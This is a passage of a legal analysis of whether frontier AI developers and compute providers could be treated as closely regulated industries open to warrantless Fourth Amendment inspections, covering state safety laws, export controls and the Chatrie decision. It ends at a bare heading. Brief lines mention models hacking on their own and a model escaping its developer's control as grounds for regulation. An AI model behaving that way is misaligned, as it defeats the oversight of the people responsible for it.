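Writers on AI law have mostly not asked whether AI development and computing services would count as closely regulated. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether a licensing system for AI would survive free speech, administrative law and due process challenges, but not Fourth Amendment ones. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) does discuss the Fourth Amendment, but through the rules on private searches, third parties and consent. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) considers how developers might monitor their users for misuse. According to the Congressional Research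 Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), legal commentary has concentrated on AI in criminal justice.

The closest discussion is by Hans, who wrote about technology companies such as Uber and Airbnb. But those companies had entered transport and housing, which governments already regulated heavily, and AI developers have not entered a market like that. None of these writers has taken a position on whether the exception could cover AI developers, so the answer has to be inferred from the inspection cases.

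### Whether a new industry can qualify

Justice Marshall's remark about nuclear power in *Dewey* is the main authority for extending the exception to new industries. The result in that case also supports this extension, because federal safety rules had covered quarries for only about twelve years when the company turned the inspector away.

One objection is that the Supreme Court's list is very short. The Court has added nothing since junkyards in 1987, and in *Patel* it used the list as a reason to exclude hotels. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents owners against the government, explains in *Warrantless Inspections of Businesses* that the listed industries generally either endanger life, as mines and guns do, or have a history of very close supervision, as liquor does. AI development has no such history, so it would have to qualify because of its danger. Marshall's remark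 was also only an illustration.

But the Court hears few of these cases, as Justice Scalia pointed out in *Patel*, and it has yet to decide one about an industry that was both new and plainly hazardous. In the kennel case, the Tenth Circuit (2024) read *Dewey* as leaving room for such an industry. A court recently rejected warrantless inspections of cannabis businesses, a newly legal trade, but according to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment*, the inspection scheme failed because it gave officers too much discretion. That flaw in the law's drafting doesn't show that a new trade can never be closely regulated.

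The first premise is therefore probably correct. It helps the government only if the regulation really is pervasive.

### The rules on AI companies in December 2026

In May 2024, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) referred to the "current absence of regulation" in the United States. President Biden had ordered developers to report their largest training runs and cloud companies to check their customers' identities, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A draft rule from January 2024 would have made American compute providers report some training runs by foreign customers, as Lu describes, but it depended partly on the revoked order.

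California and New York have since gone further, requiring large frontier developers to publish plans for managing severe risks and to update them every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) reports that on July 6, 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass such a law and the first to require an annual audit by an independent third party.

According to the law firm Akerman, the Illinois law covers companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, which the firm expected to mean perhaps a dozen companies. They must assess the risk of catastrophe, publish a report before releasing a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers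 must also file statements giving their main contacts and places of business, and pay fees to cover the scheme's running costs, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. This is the law's closest equivalent to registration. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

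All three state laws are mandatory, but none of the duties Akerman describes lets a state official enter a developer's premises. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* calls the Illinois audits "independent inspections", but the developer chooses and hires the auditor. The auditor may see whatever the audit reasonably requires, and the state attorney general gets a copy of the report.

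The main federal measure, an executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary framework for developers to share models with federal evaluators, according to the Hoover Institution (2026). The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The controls, which were mandatory while in effect, barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States (Londoño, 2026, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*). Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it withdrew the models from everyone. Fable was available again by mid-July, after private negotiations.

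Since November 19, 2026, the newest federal rule has required companies to have licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require and inspect records from people subject to the Act, and carry out checks before it grants a licence and after goods have shipped. But these powers concern controlled items and where they go. They do not provide for regular visits to check how a developer tests its models or secures its weights.

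| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Can officials enter or inspect? |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York safety laws | Mandatory for large frontier developers | No entry power; developers publish plans and make reports |
| Illinois safety law | Enacted; in force from January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | No entry power; a private auditor hired by the developer sees its materials |
| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary | No |
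| Export controls on Mythos and Fable | Mandatory when imposed in June; since lifted | Only under general export law |
| November 2026 chip rule | Mandatory for the chips it covers | Only under general export law |

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says that the three states have created "essentially a national framework". This fairly describes the laws' reach, since the few companies they cover operate nationally. But the laws mostly require a developer to write its own safety plan, follow it and disclose what happens, whereas mine operators must meet detailed government standards. *Burger* suggests that rules as limited as the junkyard law's can be enough to make an industry closely regulated, but a court would be less likely to accept that after *Patel*.

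Inspectors also need requirements to check against. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that drug companies must let inspectors into their factories so that officials can check that they meet manufacturing requirements, whereas governments do not yet know whether or how to regulate AI. The Illinois auditors will face this difficulty because, according to Akerman, AI safety auditing has no widely recognised certification standards. One technology trade association warned that the audits could become "process for process's sake".

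Comparing the states does not help the government much either. In the kennel case, nine states allowed the kind of inspection at issue, and that was too few. None of the three AI safety laws appears to allow official inspections. These laws have therefore given developers no reason to expect an inspector, even though the government could correctly argue that the number of states matters less when a few laws reach nearly every frontier developer.

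The state rules may not last in their present form. The White House wants a federal law that would override state AI laws, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would replace the three safety laws with federal rules, according to a sponsor's office cited in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is also challenging a different California law, on training data, under the First Amendment. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that experts fear a ruling for the company could undermine other disclosure laws. Under *Burger*, the "regularity" of regulation matters as well as its pervasiveness, and rules this unsettled are weak evidence of either.

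AI developers therefore did not count as closely regulated in December 2026.

### Whether a licensing system already exists

Some critics would call this description of federal law too literal, because the government already decides when companies may release frontier models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from a left-leaning think tank, points to what happened after the controls on Anthropic. On June 26, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was limiting the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In August, the administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models but did not publish it.

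Londoño, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, similarly calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) is more cautious. It notes that Anthropic had shown the government its model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, and asks how voluntary such a process can be if export controls may follow.

The order's own text, which disclaims any licensing requirement, is the best evidence against the critics. OpenAI also agreed to the request, though the Center for American Progress infers that it did so partly because of what had happened to Anthropic. The timing is the main evidence for that inference. Still, the critics are probably right about how the system works in practice, because a company that has just seen a competitor withdraw its best products can't safely treat a government request as optional.

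However, the critics' account, if accurate, would weaken the government's case for warrantless inspections. In *Dewey*, owners did not need the protection of a warrant because they knew from the law what to expect. Londoño complains that nobody outside the government knows what made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough, and that the industry could not have foreseen the export controls. An unpublished framework and a private negotiation give a company much less notice than the junkyard law in *Burger* did. And the power to delay a model's release, even if it amounts to licensing, does not include the power to search the developer's offices.

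### Whether frontier AI is dangerous enough

After *Patel*, danger is likely to be the government's best argument. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The bill containing this definition passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Akerman.

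De Mello Barreto also considers biological weapons and cyberattacks the misuses that most deserve attention. Some of the danger is already real. Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking prompted the June executive order, and the Center for American Progress refers to many recent incidents in which models hacked on their own.

A developer could object that its business resembles the hotels in *Patel*, which were not a hazardous industry even though some guests committed crimes. OpenAI told Saxena that more than a billion people regularly use its products. Nearly all of them presumably do nothing dangerous. The developer could add that mines had killed people for generations before Congress passed the 1977 Act, whereas AI laws mostly address disasters that have not yet happened. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law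 to address catastrophic risks*, the sponsor of the Illinois law said its purpose was to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

A developer that trains a model to find flaws in software creates a dangerous capability itself, whereas a hotel does not create its guests' ability to commit crimes, so the comparison with hotels fails. The danger exists inside the company before any customer uses the model, because a thief could steal the weights or the model could escape the company's control. The lack of a past catastrophe is not decisive, since Marshall wrote of nuclear power's "potential" problems, and the case for inspecting a reactor does not depend on a previous meltdown.

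But the government would need evidence beyond the word "catastrophic" in a statute. The courts in the kennel case asked for facts about the particular businesses that the state wanted to inspect. Congress could hold hearings to collect such facts, including test results, incident reports and records of attempted thefts. It would probably find enough evidence for frontier developers. The evidence would be much weaker for companies that only build products on other developers' models, so the FRONTIER Act would give them the lightest duties.

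### Whether companies would expect inspectors

Congress can give AI companies notice by passing a clear law. OpenAI and Anthropic could object that they began training models before any law made them subject to inspection, but the quarry company in *Dewey* made much the same argument and lost.

AI developers would also find it hard to claim surprise. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois audit law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that the United States should lead in creating an international agency to verify how companies use computing power, as Bernabei and colleagues report. Together, these positions show that the companies expected closer supervision of some kind, though neither amounts to consent to warrantless searches.

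Notice alone might satisfy some courts. The test that Owens applied in the massage case depends largely on notice, and that decision binds federal trial courts in California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters. But a company can often sue federal officials in its home district, so one based in Texas could sue in the Fifth Circuit, which refused to treat either medicine or charter fishing as closely regulated. A federal inspection programme would also have to satisfy the stricter courts, which would require more than notice.

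### Whether one statute can supply the regulation

The fourth premise is the weakest because it invites the circular reasoning that the Supreme Court warned against in *Patel*, in which an inspection law is used to justify itself. An AI developer could argue that a comprehensive new statute has this flaw, since it would impose rules and inspections at the same time on an industry that had operated without either.

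A court can avoid circular reasoning as the Tenth Circuit did in the kennel case, by setting aside the inspection clause and looking at the rest of the statute. Suppose one bill requires AI developers to file an annual form, pay a fee and admit inspectors. Without the inspection clause, only the form and the fee would remain, and nobody would call the industry closely regulated on that basis. Suppose a second bill requires a licence before a developer starts a very large training run, and sets standards for guarding model weights, testing models, reporting incidents, vetting staff and keeping records. Even without that bill's inspection clause, developers would work under detailed federal supervision, so it could plausibly make the industry closely regulated.

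The best reply to the charge of circularity is that the second bill's other rules would serve purposes besides justifying inspections. They would cost the companies money and change how they worked even without inspections. In *Dewey*, the Court relied on a single Act for both the safety standards and the inspections, although federal rules had covered quarries since 1966.

The Supreme Court has not settled how courts should treat rules that take effect at the same time as the inspections. Congress could reduce the legal risk by licensing AI developers first and adding warrantless inspections a few years later, as New York did with junkyards. Officials could use warrants and subpoenas in the meantime, but a few years is a long time in AI development.

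The president could not easily avoid the problem by issuing the rules himself. Mark and Scher argue that Congress would have to pass a new law for agencies to license AI, partly because courts expect Congress to clearly authorize decisions of major national importance.

### Nuclear plants and pathogen laboratories

The Supreme Court's own words suggest a comparison with nuclear power, which AI writers also often use. A nuclear operator needs a federal licence and must, under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, give resident inspectors, who have offices at the plant, "immediate unfettered access" like that of regular employees. Mark and Scher compare a reactor's required accident-prevention features with measures that isolate a model from outside networks and stop anyone from taking its weights. Bennett, writing on the forum LessWrong, says people often picture AI regulation as officials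 stationed inside the companies, like these resident inspectors. He thinks continuous supervision by people who know one company well and have extensive access to its information matters more.

In both nuclear power and AI, a rare failure could harm many people who had no dealings with the company. Both industries also have few operators and require large, expensive facilities. But their histories are very different. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear energy a government monopoly, and in 1954 Congress allowed private companies to enter the field, but only under licences. When Marshall called nuclear power a new industry in 1981, it had been under federal control from the start. AI, by contrast, developed in private companies. Industry produced 32 of the 35 most significant machine-learning systems of 2022, according to figures that Bernabei and colleagues cite.

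Inspecting an AI company also differs from inspecting a nuclear reactor. A nuclear inspector can measure radiation or check a valve against a written standard, while experts still disagree about how to tell whether an AI model is safe. A reactor holds no customers' private files, but an inspector who examines a developer's logs or a compute provider's servers may see the work and conversations of people who have nothing to do with the risk. The nuclear comparison therefore supports the claim that a dangerous new industry can qualify as closely regulated, but it does not show that AI companies have the same reduced expectation of privacy as nuclear operators.

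Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens are in some ways a closer match. Like model weights, a pathogen can do great harm if someone steals a small amount and copies it. The government publishes a list of dangerous germs and toxins, and a laboratory must register before it may keep them. Staff who handle them must pass a federal security check, and federal rules let officials inspect the sites without notice and copy the records. Congress built most of this system recently. It began with rules on transfers in 1996 and extended them to possession in 2002, after someone had mailed anthrax.

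This system also shows that a law can regulate the most dangerous part of a field without regulating all of it. Most biologists never handle a listed germ, so the registration rules do not apply to them. A law could likewise cover the most capable models and exempt other AI research.

The analogy fails because dangerous models are harder to list than dangerous pathogens. A laboratory can test whether a sample contains anthrax, and the answer does not change from year to year. A list of dangerous models would have to rely on indirect measures such as computing power, revenue or test scores, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power. Many pathogen laboratories also belong to governments or universities and depend on public money, so they are used to official oversight, which a private software company may not be. The Supreme Court has also never ruled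 on whether pathogen laboratories are closely regulated.

### Frontier developers

Congress could probably make frontier developers a closely regulated industry, but only with a law that regulates how they operate as well as authorizing inspections. Their dangers are the best documented, and the group is small enough to define. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating the large companies behind the most powerful models, rather than the models themselves, because rules tied to particular models may quickly go out of date. American law already regulates finance and insurance this way. This approach would also help in court, because a judge could look at the rules and risks of a dozen similar companies instead of asking whether "AI" as a whole is dangerous.

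The main uncertainty is how much weight a court would give to history. A 33-year record was not enough to justify the kennel inspections, and a new AI law would have no record. But kennels posed little danger, and the cases suggest that a grave enough hazard can make up for a short history. A court would disagree if it followed Justice Stewart's dissent in *Dewey* or took the Supreme Court's list as nearly complete.

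### Compute providers

The case is weaker for compute providers, and it fails if Congress defines the industry as data centres in general. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity went to uses other than AI, and says that most data centres would have no AI chips. AI's share is growing, but a law that applied to every data centre would still cover companies that store payroll records and run shop websites. The Fifth Circuit did not let the government justify tracking charter boats by the hazards of commercial fishing, and a provider without AI chips could similarly object to being inspected because of the hazards of AI.

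A narrower group would be easier to defend as closely regulated. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes covering only providers that can support very large AI projects, and only customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. *Certified Safe* (2024) suggests that a regulator could audit large data centres to detect illegal training, since few sites could then train a frontier model.

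Even these providers can argue more plausibly than developers that they resemble hotels, because they rent space on their machines and the customer decides what to do there. Existing rules also do little to support treating them as closely regulated. *Governing Through the Cloud* gives the example of data-protection law, which requires providers to keep customers' information private and so gives them little reason to expect officials to look at it.

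A provider that holds thousands of export-controlled chips, however, is in a position somewhat like a gun dealer's. The goods are valuable, someone could divert them to a forbidden buyer, and the government has an obvious reason to check that they are still there. The November 2026 rule strengthens this comparison by requiring licences for some chips inside data centres. But the rule is only a few weeks old, and its licence requirement depends on who the customers are, so a provider with no Chinese customers may have no licence under it.

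Compute providers were therefore not closely regulated in December 2026 either. Congress might be able to treat the operators of the largest AI data centres as closely regulated for inspections that count chips and check where they go. It would find it harder to justify inspecting what customers run on those chips. A company that both trains frontier models and rents out computing power could be closely regulated in one business and not in the other, as the courts' separate treatment of charter and commercial fishing suggests.

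### Small and academic developers

A university group or start-up that trains modest models is very unlikely to qualify as closely regulated, even under a new law. The Illinois law exempts it, the federal government has never supervised its work, and it lacks the computing power that makes frontier models dangerous. Mark and Scher also conclude that the First Amendment protects AI research in an academic setting. That protection would make a judge warier of letting officials read researchers' files without a warrant, though it does not settle whether the Fourth Amendment allows the search.

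Size is an imperfect guide to danger. The pathogen rules, for example, cover even a small university laboratory if it keeps anthrax. A three-person company that obtained a frontier model's weights and removed its safeguards could do more harm than a large firm selling a weak chatbot. Congress could reach that company by regulating possession of certain models, whoever holds them, but it would have to define those models precisely enough for a small developer to know whether it had one. Until Congress did so, officials who suspected such a developer could seek a warrant, or send it a subpoena that it could challenge in court.

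## Customers' data held by compute providers

The provider of a data centre owns its premises, its business records and usually the chips, while its customers own the files they store and process there. If Congress made large AI data centres closely regulated, the provider would have a weaker claim to keep inspectors out, but its customers would not have entered a regulated trade. A hospital that rents chips to train a model for reading X-rays is in much the same position as the passengers in the New York car-service case, whose trips appear in records that somebody else must file.

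Inspectors in regulated trades have always seen some customer information, such as the names in a gun dealer's sales records. Courts have given more protection to private things that other people keep on the premises. At Yonkers Raceway, officials could search the barns without a warrant but not the rooms where workers lived. As Justice Alito noted in his *Chatrie* dissent, a person can't rely on a violation of somebody else's Fourth Amendment rights, so a court might not let a provider object on a customer's behalf. Customers may therefore have to defend their own rights, though they may not know that an inspector has visited.

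### What an inspector could learn

| Information | Examples | How the provider comes to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and power | Chip serial numbers, electricity use | It runs the building |
| Billing and identity | Names, addresses, payment details | Customers supply it to open an account |
| Length and size of a run | Number of chips, hours of use | It measures use to send bills and manage its machines |
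| Contents | Code, training data, weights | Customers store them, often in encrypted form |

A provider can estimate the size of a training run without opening a customer's files. If a customer uses 50,000 chips for 60 days (about 5.2 million seconds), and each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the total is roughly 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Illinois safety law. The total does not show whether the customer trained one large model, trained ten smaller ones, or answered users' questions. Lu adds that computing power is a poor guide to what a model is for, and that a customer could split a project into pieces small enough to escape notice. An inspector who wants to know whether a model is dangerous will therefore often want the contents of the customer's files, which the customer has the best claim to keep private.

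### From bank records to phone locations

The third-party doctrine comes from two decisions about business records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cancelled cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and so had taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a telephone subscriber dialled, which it distinguished from the contents of the calls.

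*Carpenter* limited the doctrine in 2018. Police had ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court refused to treat these records like cheques or dialled numbers because they revealed far more about him and because he had not really shared them, since a phone produces them automatically and people can hardly take part in modern life without a phone.

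In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court extended this reasoning to records that a user had chosen to create. Virginia police had a warrant ordering Google to search its Location History records for phones within 150 metres of a robbed credit union. Google produced anonymous data on 19 users, then further data on nine, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. In June 2026, the Court held 6–3 that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented.

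Location History recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Kagan noted that people used it as a personal journal they could consult and edit, so it resembled the emails, documents, photographs and calendars that a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are stored on Google's servers. The government replied that the feature was optional and only about a third of account holders had turned it on. Kagan answered that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on, sometimes warning that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, and did not tell them how often or how precisely it would track them. Almost everything people do on a smartphone requires opting in to something, so the government's argument would have left little protected.

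Gorsuch would have dropped both the privacy test and the third-party doctrine. He asked whether the data was among Chatrie's "papers" or "effects", the Amendment's words for a person's documents and belongings. He thought it was, because Google's agreement called it the user's information and let Chatrie edit, export or delete it. Gorsuch reasoned that Chatrie could still own data held by Google, just as a driver who hands his keys to a valet still owns the car.

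The justices did not decide whether the warrant was valid or, if it was not, whether prosecutors could still use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. *4th Circ. Told Geofence Warrant Doesn't Meet New Standards* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that the Fourth Circuit was still hearing arguments about the warrant's validity in September. *Miller* and *Smith* remain good law. Kagan said nothing about regulatory inspections. She described a warrant as the general requirement for searches "to discover evidence of a crime", so a customer who persuades a court that an inspector has conducted a search must still show that it was unreasonable. The government might need only an administrative warrant. *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* (Lopez, 2026) suggests that the looser standard for such warrants could lead courts to accept even some geofence searches.

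### Whether *Chatrie* protects a company's training records

In *New Draft Article* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Stanford law professor Orin Kerr says the decision could be read as a rule about location, a rule about mobile phones, or a rule about all records that companies hold. Only the third reading would clearly add protection for training records. The first would add none, and the second probably none, because a business that rents thousands of chips is not using a phone.

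The opinion gives some support to the narrower readings. Its holding mentions only location, and much of its reasoning depends on how hard it is to live without a phone. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Kerr says people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones than at home. A company that rents computing power, by contrast, could buy its own machines instead, and the Court said in *Morton Salt* that corporations cannot claim the same privacy as individuals.

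But Kagan's point about ownership applies to training files at least as well as to location records. A developer wrote the code, assembled the data and paid for the computation that produced the weights. It regards all of these as its own and gives them to the provider to process, not to read. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* predicts that courts will be more likely to protect material the more a user treats it as his own. Even Alito's dissent helps customers a little. He argued that *Miller* applied because Google, like the bank, was not a "neutral custodian" and used the data for its own business, including advertising. According to Lu, Amazon's policy is not to use customers' content for any purpose without their consent. A provider that keeps such a promise is much closer to a neutral custodian than Google was. But Alito also thought that an order to produce documents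 was not traditionally a search at all, and that argument would still defeat the customer.

Lawyers disagree about how far lower courts will extend *Chatrie*. Solove (2026), in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, says that it dramatically curtails the third-party doctrine, and NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says that it casts serious doubt on applying the doctrine to digital information. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* more cautiously treats the passage about emails and documents as dicta, remarks that do not bind other courts. It also notes that the highest courts of Colorado and Pennsylvania had already disagreed about whether police need a warrant to learn who searched for particular words online. Lopez expects judges to narrow the ruling over time, because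 they will mostly apply it in cases where the search found evidence of a crime.

The broader view is more persuasive for the contents of a customer's files. *Patel* protected registers that the hotels held themselves, and *See* protected a warehouse although nobody lived there. It would be odd if a business lost its protection by moving the same papers to a rented server, as most businesses now do with some of their files.

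Lu compares billing and usage records, such as the amount of computing power a customer buys and the logs of its use, to the dialled numbers in *Smith*. Several appeals courts have also found no reasonable expectation of privacy in an IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Civil regulators already use this rule. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that the First Circuit let the Internal Revenue Service summon a customer's records from a cryptocurrency exchange, and that the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

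Lu wrote before *Chatrie*, which makes the line between usage and contents less reliable. Location History was also a log that a company's system generated, but the Court protected it because of what it revealed and because users treated it as theirs. Lu's conclusion probably still holds for monthly totals of chip-hours, which reveal little about anyone's private life and which the provider needs for billing. It is less secure for second-by-second readings, if they are detailed enough to show how a customer designs its models.

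### When a provider searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. If a provider looks through a customer's files for its own reasons and finds something alarming, it can usually tell the authorities, and officials may look at what the provider has already seen. If the provider searches on the government's behalf, it becomes a government agent and the Amendment applies to its search.

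Appeals courts use different tests to tell the two situations apart, as Lu explains:

- The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own ends.
- The First Circuit weighs the government's part in starting the search, its control over the search and the company's main aim.
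- The Sixth and Eighth Circuits ask whether the company performed a public function, acted under compulsion or cooperated with the government, and any one of these is enough.

Most of the relevant decisions concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images if they find them, but does not require them to look. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), which is unrelated to the bank case of the same name, the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not a government agent when it compared customers' files with the digital fingerprints of known images. No law had required Google to make the comparison. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's short statement that it had an independent business purpose for monitoring its platform.

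Lu applies the same distinction to AI. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule on foreign training runs would not have made a provider a government agent, because it covered only runs the provider knew about and did not require any scanning. A law that made providers examine training data for signs of a dangerous model probably would. Providers could argue that they have their own reason to check, since their terms already forbid some malicious uses. But Lu found no public sign that the leading providers look into the details of the models their customers train, and if they started only when a law required it, their checks would be hard to describe as voluntary.

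*Chatrie* makes this argument easier for customers. Google's computers did the searching, but the Court treated the police as having searched when they obtained the results. When the government compels a provider to search a customer's data, the customer may not need to meet the tests for whether the provider acted as the government's agent. Those tests matter more when a provider monitors its customers without an order, perhaps because officials have encouraged it to.

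A regulator may need a warrant to open files that a provider sends voluntarily, if the provider's software flagged a training run as suspicious but no employee opened the files first. In the cases about abuse images, the Ninth and Tenth Circuits held that an official who opens such a file goes beyond the private search and needs a warrant. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagreed, and the Sixth relied on the accuracy of Google's matching. That reasoning would not easily extend to AI, because software can match a known image almost exactly, whereas a judgement that a training run looks dangerous is much less certain.

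### Whether customers consent through the terms of service

If a provider's terms of service reserve the right to inspect files, the government might argue that customers agreed to a search. Lu shows that courts are divided on this argument. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal court in California held that a user of Microsoft's storage service had consented by accepting terms that let the company examine and disclose his files. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that an internet provider's right to look at emails did not remove the sender's expectation of privacy. A third court, in New York, distinguished between a passing mention of the police in the terms and a clear statement that the company would actively help them.

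The Supreme Court may settle the question. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues, 2026) asks it to decide whether, after *Chatrie*, a user who accepts such terms has authorised a warrantless government search. Permission for the company to look does not obviously extend to officials, just as a tenant who lets the landlord in to fix a boiler has not consented to a police search.

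The leading providers' current terms would give the government little help. Lu found that Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's terms leave customers in control of their data and don't say the company will monitor content for law enforcement. Congress could require providers to add a monitoring clause, but it would then resemble the Yonkers racetrack waiver, which counted as notice but not as free consent. A customer that has a large legal department and negotiates its own contract would have more trouble claiming it had not understood the terms.

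### Whether encryption changes anything

Customers of all three companies can encrypt their files and may be able to keep the keys themselves. They can also use confidential computing, in which the chip processes data in an isolated environment that the provider's staff cannot see into. Lu argues that these precautions support a reasonable expectation of privacy, much as a lock on a briefcase does. One federal trial court has compared encrypted files to things in an opaque container, and another relied partly on passwords and encryption in finding that an employee had a reasonable expectation of privacy in a laptop.

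Kerr argued the opposite in 2001, saying that encryption cannot create an expectation of privacy. Part of his reasoning was that encrypting a message is like writing it in code or in a foreign language, and the Fourth Amendment has never protected people from officials who work out what a message means. On this view, officials who lawfully hold an encrypted file can decrypt it without conducting a further search. Lu reports the usual reply that anyone can learn a language, but an encryption key is unique and practically impossible to guess, so it keeps people out as a lock does. She also thinks the Supreme Court's later decisions on phones and tracking show that it has become more willing to treat digital data as different.

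The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Kerr's argument concerns what protection encryption adds, and a file may be protected for another reason. The Court protected Chatrie's location records even though Google could read them and used them in its business. If a customer's weights are private because they belong to the customer, they are private whether or not they are encrypted. Kerr's argument would matter most if an inspector had lawfully copied a provider's storage drives for another purpose and then tried to decrypt them.

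Encryption has a more immediate practical effect, because a provider without the key cannot hand over readable files. An inspector would have to go to the customer or order the provider to build a way around the encryption. Lu thinks a general order to build such workarounds would probably also violate the First Amendment, by compelling companies to write code that contradicts their public promises.

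### What the Stored Communications Act adds

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 because, according to Lopez, Fourth Amendment law was not tailored to new forms of electronic communication. The Act restricts disclosures about customers by companies that carry messages or that offer storage or computer processing to the public. That description fits a company that rents out computing power, but not a developer that only trains models on its own machines.

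The Act gives more protection to contents than to other records. The government can use an administrative subpoena to get basic account details, including a customer's name, means of payment and session times. For more detailed records it generally needs a court order, which requires specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation. WilmerHale notes that the Act already requires a warrant for stored content. However, the text lets the government obtain some content from a remote processing service with only a subpoena or court order if it notifies the customer. In *Warshak*, the Sixth Circuit held that obtaining emails this way, without a warrant, was unconstitutional.

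These rules would help customers even if courts read *Chatrie* narrowly, but they are poorly suited to AI inspections. A routine inspection is not a criminal investigation, so an inspector might be unable to get the court order required for detailed usage records. Warrants for content must be issued under the rules of criminal procedure, so an administrative warrant might not be enough. A customer would also have to show that a training set or a file of weights counts as a communication, or as something produced by processing one. Congress could resolve these problems by amending the Act, but an amendment could not reduce the customer's constitutional protection.

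### Three requests at a data centre

Suppose Congress has validly made large AI data centres closely regulated. Each licensed provider must keep a register of its chips and of how many each customer uses, and the law lets inspectors check both on scheduled visits. A drug company rents hundreds of racks at one of these centres. It has no licence to develop frontier models and says it doesn't need one.

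The inspector first asks for an inventory of the racks. The provider must supply it, and the inspector may compare the serial numbers with the register. The drug company has no good objection, because the chips belong to the provider and a serial number reveals nothing about the company's work. The company could have a good objection if it owned the machines and kept them in a locked cage. Opening the cage would then be a physical intrusion on the company's property, and the provider's licence might not justify it.

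Next, the inspector asks for the company's training logs, which include two kinds of record. The first is the provider's own meter reading, which shows that the company used 50,000 chips for 60 days. The inspector may see it because it is in the register the law requires. The second is the set of logs written by the company's software, which name its data sets and record each change to its settings and how well the model performed. These are the company's working papers, stored on a rented disk. The inspection law does not mention them, and the company probably has a reasonable expectation of privacy in them, so the provider should refuse to hand them over.

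Finally, the inspector asks for the weights. The provider's licence does not authorize the inspector to take them, and if the company holds the only decryption key, the provider could not supply a readable copy. If the inspector ordered the provider's engineers to extract the weights while the chips were using them, the engineers would be conducting a search on the government's behalf.

The inspector still has lawful options. The register shows a run of about 10²⁶ operations by a company without a licence, which is a good reason to ask questions. The regulator can send the company a subpoena, or officials can use the register to ask a magistrate for a warrant. In an emergency they could act without a warrant, since *Chatrie* did not change that exception. If the company did hold a developer's licence, its own expectation of privacy might be lower, but the inspector would need authority under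 the rules for developers, not those for data centres.

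## What a law authorising inspection of licensed AI companies would have to contain

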